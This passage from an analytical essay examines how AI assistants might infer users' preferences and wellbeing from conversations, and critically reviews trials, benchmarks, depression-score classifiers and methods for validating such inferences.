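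Assistants can meet a milder version of this. Suppose the nurse has applied for day shifts four times, and her hospital has refused each time. She now says that she prefers nights, and the assistant stores this. When a day post opens, the assistant leaves it out of her job suggestions, so she loses the chance to choose it because of a preference she formed when she had no choice. Telling her about the post would take almost no effort and wouldn't require the assistant to decide what is good for her. If she turned down a real offer, that would be much better evidence that she likes nights, though she might also turn it down out of habit after ten years.

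### Wanting something and benefiting from it

People sometimes choose what they expect will make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater wellbeing. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours and a job paying $140,000 with less sleep. The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they differed, people's expectations about purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status helped to explain the choice.

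In 2014 the same team published a study of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings implied different trade-offs, for instance between prestige and other features of a job, than their expected happiness did. People care about things other than happiness, so a gap between choice and happiness needn't be a mistake. But both studies relied on people's predictions of their own wellbeing, which can be wrong.

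Trials that take AI away can measure how people fare without it. The ChatGPT trial by Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Most used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Their daily use revealed a preference for ChatGPT, but those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03).

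That is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI made no difference. Two weeks after people resumed using AI, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02). Only 442 people answered this later survey, and the two estimates are well within each other's margins of error, so this doesn't show that the effect had grown.

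The abstainers also may not have fully gone back to their old habits. They reported spending less time on AI than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people chose to share showed no significant difference. If the abstainers' reports are right, some of the later benefit may come from continuing to use AI less.

The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or on its broader measure of psychological wellbeing, either at the end of the two weeks or later, though the abstainers reported feeling more competent and autonomous at the later survey. All participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have affected their answers. More of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%) missed the survey at the end of the two weeks, but adjusting for this changed the estimates little.

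So the trial doesn't show that these people would be better off without AI. Someone could reasonably accept being very slightly lonelier in return for finishing work sooner. The trial's results also don't cover people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the ones who benefit from it most or depend on it most.

People also show what they want by taking advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even when the problem was very serious, 62% said they had followed it.

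Right after the conversation, people who had received personal advice had wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up it was 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny. People who followed the personal advice reported greater gains in wellbeing than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. This suggests that the greater gains reflect something about people who act on suggestions, or say they do, rather than the quality of the personal advice.

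The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than no conversation. It covered a single session with a 2024 model, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies. A general wellbeing score can also miss specific benefits. Good advice could fix a stiff shoulder without changing a score built from questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and work.

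Encouraging people to talk to AI more often doesn't seem to help with loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. Talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is the researchers' public registry entry for what appears to be the same trial. They planned to compare people nudged to have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days with people who carried on as usual.

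Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, did slightly better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people were required to use the app twice a week and used it 3.5 days a week on average. They became calmer than the control group by 0.04 standard deviations, with no effect on negative feelings. The researchers took the extra use as a sign of the app's appeal, but if so, the appeal was considerably larger than the measured benefit to mood.

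### From old chats to a prediction about one person

To personalise a reply, a memory system has to pick something out of an old chat, generalise it, store it and later judge whether it is relevant to a new request. Generalising is the hardest part to check. Suppose the nurse has asked for a short email three times, and that she would ask for one 90% of the time if she likes short emails in general but half the time if she has no general preference. Starting from even odds, three independent requests raise the probability of a general preference to 85%. But if all three emails went to the same impatient manager, they are closer to a single request, which would raise the probability to only 64%. A profile that stores "User prefers short emails" lacks the information needed to tell these cases apart.

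Most benchmarks test whether a model can use a predefined preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) planted preferences in conversations, then asked questions they were relevant to. After about ten turns, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless the prompt included a reminder. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) used long simulated histories in which a user's tastes changed. Leading models picked the reply that suited the user's current profile about half the time.

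Both results come from early 2025 models, and newer ones should do much better. But even a perfect score would leave open the harder problem of inferring preferences like the nurse's, which may shift with the question. The benchmarks score models against preferences assigned to invented users, and no such answer key exists for the nurse.

The effect of personalisation on real people has so far been small. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o access to a person's details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 standard deviations compared with impersonal advice. But people who got personalised advice were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. An assistant with years of memories might have a larger effect, good or bad.

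Researchers have also tried to simulate particular people, which comes closer to testing whether a model can infer what someone wants. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. The model's answers to a large social survey matched the participants' own 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

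That comparison is fairer than raw accuracy, since a model can't be expected to predict random variation in people's answers. But simulations given only people's demographic details scored about 71% on the same measure, so the two-hour interview added roughly 14 points. Much of the simulations' apparent knowledge of individuals came from what people like them tend to say.

A model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time, depending on the day. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always says yes will be right 90% of the time. A simulation can therefore score near 100% relative to a person's own consistency without capturing everything stable about them.

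A model can also predict people's answers accurately without being able to tell people apart. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", language models supplied with hundreds of each person's earlier answers, across 19 studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, yet their answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those of their human counterparts. This can happen when most people answer near the middle of a scale, because a model that always picks the middle will usually be close. The correlation matters more to a user paying for an assistant that knows them in particular.

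Asking people directly works better, at least for personality. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people and estimated their personality traits. Its estimates had correlations of up to 0.44 with standard questionnaire scores. Even the highest correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation in those scores, and the interviewer's part in the conversation is a new source of error.

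### An AI interviewer asks what people really want

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), the company's AI interviewer spoke with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then followed up on their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews by the one thing each person most wanted.

The largest group, at 18.8%, wanted to do better work. But many people who began by talking about productivity named a different goal when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to handle their emails, for example, turned out to want more time with family. Anthropic classified 11.1% as wanting time for family, friends, hobbies or rest. That figure includes people who named free time from the start, so it doesn't show how many changed their answers.

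Anthropic treats the later answer as the true one, writing that the wish to automate emails became "in actuality" a wish for family time. This is plausible, since people often want one thing for the sake of another. A thumbs rating or a multiple-choice question would have recorded only the preference for faster emails. An assistant that knows the purpose can serve it better, for example by suggesting that the nurse skip an email instead of helping her write it faster.

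An interviewer's question about someone's underlying hope implies that they have one and that it is deeper than getting through their inbox. Few people would answer that they hope to get through more email. The question also gives people a reason to look for an answer that nearly everyone approves of, such as time with family.

*Interview with Claude* (2025), an unverified transcript that an anonymous participant says comes from one of these interviews, illustrates the difficulty. The participant wanted an assistant that would use their messages and calendar to further their interests and career. Asked about the "larger hope" behind this, they talked about being organised, not forgetting things, and having AI buy the groceries. The interviewer then suggested that "the deeper goal" was to free up mental bandwidth for the work that mattered to them, and asked whether that sounded right. The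 participant replied "Yeah" and went on to describe how hard life was with ADHD.

The suggestion fairly summarized much of what the participant had said, but they hadn't offered it as their goal, and agreeing was easier than correcting it. They then volunteered a wish for "genuine help" with ADHD, which is better evidence of what they wanted than their agreement. A classifier that reads the whole transcript may attribute the interviewer's words to the participant. Anthropic says researchers work with the tool to validate its findings, but checking that a theme appears in the transcripts doesn't show who introduced it.

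People don't accept everything an interviewer or an AI suggests. Lichtenstein's student kept both of his rankings under much heavier pressure, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But the student was defending answers he had already given several times, and someone who has never considered what they want from AI has no earlier answer to defend. The interviewer's proposal was also flattering, unlike Lichtenstein's.

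A person may also form a preference while answering, rather than reveal one she already had or adopt one from the interviewer. For example, someone who has never asked herself why she wants to save time might work out a sincere answer during the interview. That answer could be closer to her informed preference than her first reply, because she had thought about it for longer, but she might also no longer hold it the next morning.

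Anthropic could learn more by randomly varying the follow-up question. The interviewer could ask some people what saving time would make possible at work, ask others the same about home, and invite the rest to say more. If the share who mention family changes with the wording, the interviewer is supplying part of the answer. Asking everyone again a month later, without the lead-in, would show whether the wish lasted.

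How people use the time they save would be even better evidence. One office worker in Colombia told the interviewer that AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. This is still self-report, but it describes something they had already done, and a follow-up question is less likely to make someone report an event that never happened than a hope they didn't have before.

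## Reading wellbeing from conversation

An interviewer's questions can shape the answers. A model can avoid this by estimating wellbeing from conversations people were having anyway, and it can include people who never fill in a form. Tieleman and colleagues describe this as monitoring depression "without self-report", although a message about how someone feels is also self-report.

The case for replacing questionnaires in this way depends on three claims: people's messages reflect how they are doing, models can infer this from them, and the resulting estimate is more accurate than a questionnaire answer. One claim can be true without the others. The nurse's remark about sleep reflects something real, and a model might interpret it correctly, but nine questions about her past two weeks could still assess her wellbeing more accurately.

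### Depression scores from a week of therapy chats

The strongest evidence for passive reading comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy app called Ash. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for the company and hold equity in it, studied 3,953 users who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages (median 80) with Ash in the following week. The team took an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and replaced the part that generates words with one that predicts the user's PHQ-9 total. They trained it on 3,111 of the users, chose between versions using another 420, and tested it on the remaining 422.

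The predictions correlated at 0.67 with those 422 users' own scores and accounted for about 45% of the variation. The team cites earlier studies that reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 with Facebook posts and text messages, and at most 0.45 with psychotherapy transcripts. People open a therapy app to talk about their mood, sleep and daily life, so their messages cover much of what the PHQ-9 measures.

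The average error was 3.98 points. The users' scores averaged 16, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If the scores followed a bell curve, guessing 16 for everyone without reading anything would give an average error of about 5.1 points. Compared with that guess, reading a week of conversation reduced the error by roughly a fifth.

The screening results also need to be read in light of how many users scored 10 or more (81.8%). When the model put someone above that threshold, it was right 91% of the time, but flagging all 422 test users would have been right 80% of the time. The model also flagged 36% of the users who had scored below 10, and such false alarms would make up a much larger share of flags on an ordinary assistant. A fairer summary is that, given one user from above the threshold and one from below it, the model would score the first higher 88% of the time.

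Models have done less well with wellbeing in the wider sense. In the Scottish lockdown recordings, predictions from the best of the 12 models that Loweimi and colleagues tested correlated at 0.44 with speakers' total Ryff scores. Their abstract reports a rank correlation of up to 0.8, but on only 80% of the data, after they left out the speakers whose scores the model predicted worst.

Leaving out the least accurate quarter of predictions would alone raise a correlation of 0.44 to about 0.75, assuming bell-shaped scores and predictions with the right average and spread. It would also give random guesses a correlation of about 0.46. Nobody could do this with new users, because identifying the least accurate predictions requires already knowing the users' scores.

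### Why the estimates crowd towards the middle

Tieleman and colleagues' model did worst with the least and most depressed users:

| User's own PHQ-9 score | Users tested | Placed in the right band | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 31 | 3.1 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 46 | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 54 | 3.1 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 51 | 5.0 |

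It placed 18 of the 29 minimal cases in the mild band and 10 in higher bands. It also placed 20 of the 127 severe cases in the moderate band or below. The team reports that 88% of predictions fell within one band of the correct one, but labelling everyone "moderately severe" would have put 80% within one band.

This pull towards the average, like the narrow spread of the life-satisfaction predictions, comes from incomplete information. For a model tuned to minimise squared error, the average prediction for users who scored x is

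mean + r² × (x − mean).

With a mean of 16 and r = 0.67, users who scored 2 would get an average prediction of 9.7, just under the screening threshold, and users who scored 24 would get 19.6. A developer could rescale the predictions to restore their spread, but this would increase the average error.

The team tried to counter the pull, which was worse at the low end because only 3.2% of their users had minimal symptoms. They had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores for users who hadn't completed the questionnaire, and added 521 users with estimates below 10 to the training data. They then used their own partly trained model to estimate scores for another 1,892. They also tried giving rare scores more weight, and averaged the two approaches. When each band counted equally, the error fell from 4.67 to 4.22 points. The gain is real because the test used only self-reported scores.

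It didn't solve the problem, though. The final model placed two of the 422 test users in the minimal band. A company using the model to estimate how many of its users were well would conclude that almost none were.

### Clues from the other side of the conversation

The model's input included Ash's messages as well as the users', and Tieleman and colleagues report no test on users' messages alone. The missing test matters because an interviewer's words can reveal the answer.

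Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, showed this with 189 interviews that many researchers use to test depression detectors. An animated interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, spoke to each participant using a stock of 191 phrases. The team trained one model on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's. They compared the models by F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are right, averaged here over the depressed and non-depressed groups.

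The model that saw only Ellie's words scored 0.88, and the one that saw only the participants' words scored 0.85. With 35 interviews in the evaluation set, those scores correspond to four and five mistakes, a difference too small to show that Ellie's words were more informative. But a model could evidently do just as well without reading anything the participants said.

It did so by learning Ellie's follow-up questions. When someone said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie would ask how long ago and whether they still went to therapy. The model relied mostly on these follow-ups and gave little weight to the question about diagnosis, which Ellie could ask anyone. A second type of model scored 0.84 on Ellie's words from both the whole interview and the second half alone, but only 0.60 on the first half, which came before most of the questions about mental health.

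*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shortcuts in two more sets of interviews. In one, recorded in Italian, a model that saw only the interviewers' words scored 0.98, compared with 0.79 for a model that saw only the participants'. Both scores came from the same data the team used to choose the best version of each model. On held-out interviews, the same type of model scored lower with the interviewer's words than with the participants' in Ellie's original interviews (0.53 against 0.68), but higher in a later, fully automated set (0.56 against 0.40).

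An assistant's replies contain the same kind of clues. If the nurse writes that she feels hopeless, the assistant may express sympathy, ask whether she is safe and name a helpline. A classifier can learn to rely on the mention of a helpline. This works as long as the assistant responds the same way, because its response depends on what she wrote. But if an update makes the assistant quicker to mention helplines, the classifier will rate users as more depressed even if they haven't changed. Testing on held-out users, as Slingshot did, wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all have talked to the same version of the assistant.

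A company can check whether its classifier relies on the assistant's replies by running it on users' messages alone and seeing whether accuracy drops sharply.

### What the ChatGPT classifiers tracked

Phang and colleagues separated the two sides of the conversation in most of their narrower classifiers. They also compared the classifiers' results with pop-up survey answers from about 400 ChatGPT users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the narrower ones for affection and seeking support. This is decent evidence that the classifiers pick up how people relate to ChatGPT, but it shows much less about how their lives were going, which the survey barely covered.

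The 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), offers a closer test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, for nine combinations in all. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

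Participants who reported more loneliness at the start triggered the classifiers more often, and those who reported more contact with other people triggered them less. But Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, although two of their five broad classifiers are designed to detect them. This may be because participants reported little of either. After the first week, they averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales where 1 is the lowest possible score.

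People assigned personal topics triggered the classifiers more often than people who chose their own topics, as one would expect of people asked to reflect on a treasured memory. Yet for the same amount of use, they reported slightly less emotional dependence and slightly more loneliness. A company that treated emotional language as a sign of dependence would have wrongly ranked them as the more dependent group.

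Classifier rates can also reflect who chooses a product. Across ChatGPT use in general, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people couldn't choose, voice users did not clearly show more emotion than text users. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to pick voice. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but the people talking to it did not. A classifier that combined both speakers' words could therefore have attributed the assistant's emotion to the user.

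Long conversations cause another error. In the trial, a conversation counted as showing a narrower cue if a single message or exchange triggered the classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of each other, it will wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred, so talkative users will look more emotional than they are. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias.

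The trial's effects on wellbeing were small. For the same amount of use, people using either ChatGPT voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people using text, but the advantage faded with longer daily use. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and reported more dependence and problematic use. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the required minimum, so those who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

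Average loneliness and contact with others both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Conversations with an ordinary assistant also give classifiers less evidence of wellbeing than conversations with Ash do. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the ChatGPT conversations it analysed contained no emotional cues. For most users, a classifier would have to judge wellbeing from practical requests, such as those for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

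### Visible events and private feelings

Teenagers' messages to their friends contain far more about their lives, but models still had trouble working out how they felt. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, had 80 American adolescents donate their Instagram direct messages, about 2.4 million in all. Many came from groups at high risk of suicide. Ten open models read messages from the 30 days that the questionnaires covered and predicted each participant's answers. The team's most successful method of searching the messages gave these average correlations:

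| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 0.38 |
| Discrimination online | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers, such as insults or exclusion | 0.27 |
| Belonging | 0.05 |
| Social media disturbing sleep | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 |
| Support from friends online | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −0.23 |

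With so few participants, a correlation of −0.22 is barely distinguishable from zero, so we shouldn't conclude that the models tended to rate support higher when it was lower. The correlation of 0.38 is more clearly above zero, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.55.

The three measures that worked concern events, such as insults or conversations about self-harm, which appear in the messages. The model only has to work out whom they concerned. The other measures depend much more on how the person experienced what happened. For example, someone who receives many comforting messages may be the person in the group who most needs comfort. One model predicted a support score of 3.8 from messages in which friends listened and offered practical help, but the participant had answered 0. Another treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of belonging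 and predicted the maximum score of 7, but the participant scored 2.

The models also made mistakes when participants didn't mention something. One model found no mention of anxiety about being offline or of skipping activities to stay online, so it predicted a score of 0 for problematic use, but the participant had scored 3.33.

Searching for everyday phrases instead of the questionnaire's own wording improved most of the predictions but made those for support less accurate. As with Peng and Toubia's digital twins, predictions could also be accurate on average yet fail to tell people apart. On a closeness measure where 100% is an exact match, predictions of how much participants compared themselves with others scored 83%, despite the correlation of −0.14. These predictions had less than half the spread of the real scores.

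Larger models would probably find more of the relevant messages and attribute them to the right people, but they still couldn't detect a feeling that an adolescent never expressed. Ash's users often expressed their feelings, which is probably the main reason Slingshot's model did so much better.

### When the transcript contradicts the form

Tieleman and colleagues suspected that some of their model's apparent errors were errors in the questionnaires. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and PHQ-9 answers of 750 users from the training data and instructed it to look equally hard for evidence for and against each score. Claude classified 10.1% of the transcripts as contradicting the score. The rate was 33.3% for minimal scores, 20.6% for mild scores, under 3% for both moderate and moderately severe scores, and 7.5% for severe scores.

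Some of the answers on the forms were surely wrong. Of the 51 users with minimal scores, 13 had answered "not at all" to all nine questions and then started talking to a therapy app. They may have clicked through the form to get to the chat, or been unwilling to admit symptoms to an app they had just installed.

A form and a transcript can differ even when both are accurate. The PHQ-9 covers the two weeks before the first conversation, and the messages came from the week after that conversation. Some people will have got worse by then. Others may have described in detail one terrible night that would hardly affect their score, because the PHQ-9 measures how often symptoms occurred.

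Symptoms are also easier to detect in text than their absence. People write that they can't sleep, but they rarely write that their appetite has been normal for two weeks. A single message can therefore contradict a low symptom score, but conversations rarely contain the evidence needed to contradict a high one.

The auditing model may have had the same bias as the model whose errors it was meant to explain. If language models tend to rate anyone in therapy as moderately depressed, they will accept moderate scores and dispute low ones, which is the pattern the audit found. A shared bias would also produce the overlap between disputed scores and prediction errors, which Tieleman and colleagues take as a sign of noise in the questionnaires.

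Even if the audit was right every time, bad forms probably account for less than half of the error. If the test data had the same share of bad forms, and each differed from the model's estimate by 10 points, they would contribute about 1 point of the 3.98-point average error. The error on the other forms would still average 3.3 points.

Slingshot judged the text only against the questionnaire, so its results can't show that the text was right when the two disagreed. To find out which was wrong, clinicians would have had to interview those users, as they did in the studies that Negeri and colleagues combined.

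### Training on self-report to go beyond it

A model trained on questionnaire scores learns to predict what people would answer. Suppose people who write tersely also tend to understate their symptoms on forms. The model will learn to give terse writers low symptom scores, and these will look accurate in testing because terse test users also tend to understate their symptoms. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), which compared chat-based personality scores with a questionnaire, calls this kind of validation "inherently circular".

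Despite this circularity, a model could still improve on its training data. Errors from a slip of the finger or an unusually bad morning can't be predicted from the text, so they largely average out over thousands of users. If all the errors were of this kind, a good enough model could come closer to the truth than the answers it learned from.

We can work out how good it would have to be. When random errors affect two measures, the correlation between them shrinks according to

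observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Because a true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the PHQ-9 has a reliability of 0.85 and the text estimate 0.90. Even if both measured the same thing, they would correlate at only about 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.67 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.77. Noise would explain some of the disagreement, but it could explain all of it only if the product of the two reliabilities were as low as 0.45.

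A similar calculation tests whether the estimate is closer to the truth than the form. Let q be the share of the variation in PHQ-9 scores that comes from real differences in depression. The scores then correlate with true depression at √q. If the questionnaire's errors are unrelated to the text estimate, the estimate correlates with true depression at 0.67/√q. For the estimate to be better,

0.67/√q > √q, which means q < 0.67.

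At least a third of the variation in the questionnaire scores would have to be error. If q is 0.85 instead, the form's correlation with the truth is 0.92 and the estimate's is 0.73. Habits that affect both what people write and which boxes they tick make the condition harder to meet, because they raise the observed correlation of 0.67 without bringing the estimate closer to the truth. The calculation applies only to the two weeks that the form covers, so a text estimate could still be the better guide to the following week if the person's state had changed.

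### Personality as a comparison

Personality changes slowly, so differences in timing matter much less than they do for depression. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three language models predicted the participants' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between predicted and actual answers on any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy".

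Inconsistent scoring doesn't explain the weak result. When another small model scored the same transcripts three times, the runs agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 1.00 for the five main traits. However, scoring one transcript repeatedly can't show whether the same person would have come across differently in another conversation. Noise in the questionnaire is also unlikely to explain the result, because even if each item had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.27 to just 0.38.

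Matšenas and colleagues got better results by asking about personality indirectly. Their chatbot held 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, using questions designed to bring out particular traits, such as whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model then scored all the transcripts. The correlations between its scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

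The two studies used different models, people and questionnaires, so the gap may have other causes. But we would expect such a gap if conversation is a better measure when it includes relevant questions. Someone who happens not to mention friends in an interview about work stress gives little evidence of how extraverted they are, and a direct question can supply that evidence.

Participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's as about equally accurate, at 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak support for either, because the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion, so they can't both have been right about everyone. Similarly, a user who finds an assistant's summary of their personality or mood plausible hasn't confirmed that it is correct.

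### What conversations add

Conversations supply reasons, which a total score leaves out. If the nurse gives the PHQ-9's sleep item the maximum of 3, the form can't show whether worry keeps her awake or construction noise does when she gets home from a night shift. Her messages might, and the two problems call for different help. A system could pass on this context without converting it into a score. Ding and colleagues suggest separating what a system observed, what it inferred and what the messages leave unclear. For instance, the system could note that friends had offered help several times, but that the messages didn't show whether the person felt supported.

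Contradictions between a user's questionnaire answers and her conversation are useful even when nobody knows which is wrong. If she answers "not at all" to nine questions on a form and later writes that she can't get out of bed, an assistant can mention the difference and ask about it. She may have rushed the form, or she may have caught flu since completing it.

Messages can also reveal a change between surveys, although it isn't clear how well a model could measure one. Slingshot's average error implies that individual errors have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the errors in two weekly estimates were independent, a user's estimate would have to move by about 14 points to be distinguishable from noise at the usual 95% level. If each person's errors were mostly stable, with a correlation of 0.8 from week to week, 6 points would be enough. Tieleman and colleagues note that clinicians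 generally regard 5 points as a meaningful change. They tested each user only once, so they couldn't estimate how stable the errors are. They say the model needs testing on changes within individuals before anyone uses it for alerts.

Users sometimes state a change in their wellbeing directly, so the system doesn't have to estimate it. If the nurse writes that she slept through the night for the first time since June, she has reported an improvement and roughly when it came, and a check-in card about today would have recorded neither.

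## How to validate an inference about a user

When a user writes that she finally slept through the night, an assistant can take her word for it. A score computed from her messages needs more support, and how much depends on how the company uses it. The testing specialist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that researchers validate an interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than the test itself. Michael Kane later turned this view into a method, in which the developer writes out every claim that connects the messages to the decision and tests the claims most likely to be false most rigorously.

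Suppose a company wants its assistant to behave differently when it judges a user to be low. It will criticise more gently, suggest smaller tasks and encourage the user to see friends. This use depends on five claims:

1. The score reflects what the user wrote about herself, and not the assistant's replies, a story she is writing or a friend's problem.
2. Her other conversations that week would give a similar score.
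3. What she writes follows how she feels.
4. Enough of the users below the company's threshold really are low.
5. The new behaviour helps those users more than it harms the users the company has misjudged.

Even if each of the five claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. The claims also need different evidence. People can check the first by rereading conversations, and a developer can check the second by scoring two halves of someone's week separately. The third and fourth need an outside standard, and the fifth needs an experiment. A company that only wanted to track its users' average mood wouldn't need the fourth and fifth claims, but it would have to show that the classifier's errors stayed the same from month to month.

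Low, Mair and colleagues report in *Text Psychometrics* that researchers mainly check text models against labels that people assigned after reading the same text. The paper calls this a double standard, because no psychologist would publish a questionnaire on so little evidence. In one example, someone writes that they feel alone and find therapy useless, then ends with "I want out." A human reader and a model might both label the message suicidal, but the writer may have meant that they wanted to leave therapy. The matching labels would show that the model interprets the message as a human reader does, but they would be weak evidence that the writer is suicidal.

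### Two traits, two methods

A low-mood classifier can agree with a mood questionnaire and still mostly measure something else, such as how emotionally people write. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes checking for this kind of problem by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

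Here is an invented example. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Low mood, questionnaire | Loneliness, questionnaire | Low mood, classifier | Loneliness, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Loneliness, questionnaire | 0.48 | (0.80) | | |
| Low mood, classifier | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.89) | |
| Loneliness, classifier | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 | (0.89) |

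The classifier's scores for low mood and loneliness correlate at 0.77, while its low-mood scores correlate with the questionnaire's at only 0.40. A company that looked only at the low-mood scores would miss this, and might be satisfied with the 0.40 and a reliability of 0.89. Some correlation between low mood and loneliness is real, because lonely people do tend to be low. But the two correlate at only 0.48 on the questionnaire, and even that figure may be inflated by people who give gloomy answers to everything.

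These correlations would arise if the two traits correlated at 0.5 and the variance in each classifier score were 25% trait, 64% emotional writing style and 11% noise, while the variance in each questionnaire score were 64% trait, 16% answering habits and 20% noise. Under those assumptions, a user who writes one standard deviation more emotionally than average gets the same increase in her low-mood score as someone whose mood is 1.6 standard deviations worse. Requiring both classifiers to agree before the assistant acts would give little extra protection against false alarms, because emotional writing raises both scores.

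This works only if the methods are independent. A classifier trained on questionnaire scores, as Slingshot's was, may copy the questionnaire's biases, and its agreement with the questionnaire would then overstate convergent validity. Low and colleagues describe a text model for detecting paranoia that did better than most on these tests. Its scores correlated positively with clinicians' ratings of paranoia but negatively with measures of anxiety and depression, so it evidently wasn't just detecting distress.

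### What to check the inference against

No single criterion covers all five claims.

| Criterion | What it can catch | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical interview | A high score without a disorder, or a disorder the text didn't show | Expensive; depends on the interviewer and on what the person will admit |
| Experience sampling (short questions several times a day) | A passing mood mistaken for a bad month | Still self-report; people tire of it |
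| Reports by friends or family | Withdrawal or irritability that the user doesn't mention | They see only part of her life, and asking them exposes her |
| Later behaviour | Forecasts that don't come true | Serious events are rare, and the same act can have several causes |
| Delayed judgement | Advice that seemed good and turned out badly | Hindsight, forgetting and lasting false beliefs |
| Randomised change in use | Inferences that are accurate but don't help | Shows an average effect, not whether one user's score was right |

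The interview comes closest to a gold standard for depression, but its own errors make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, and the interview identifies 85% of them and wrongly diagnoses 5% of the rest. It will diagnose 85 + 45 = 130 people. A perfect classifier would flag only 85 of those 130, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 65%.

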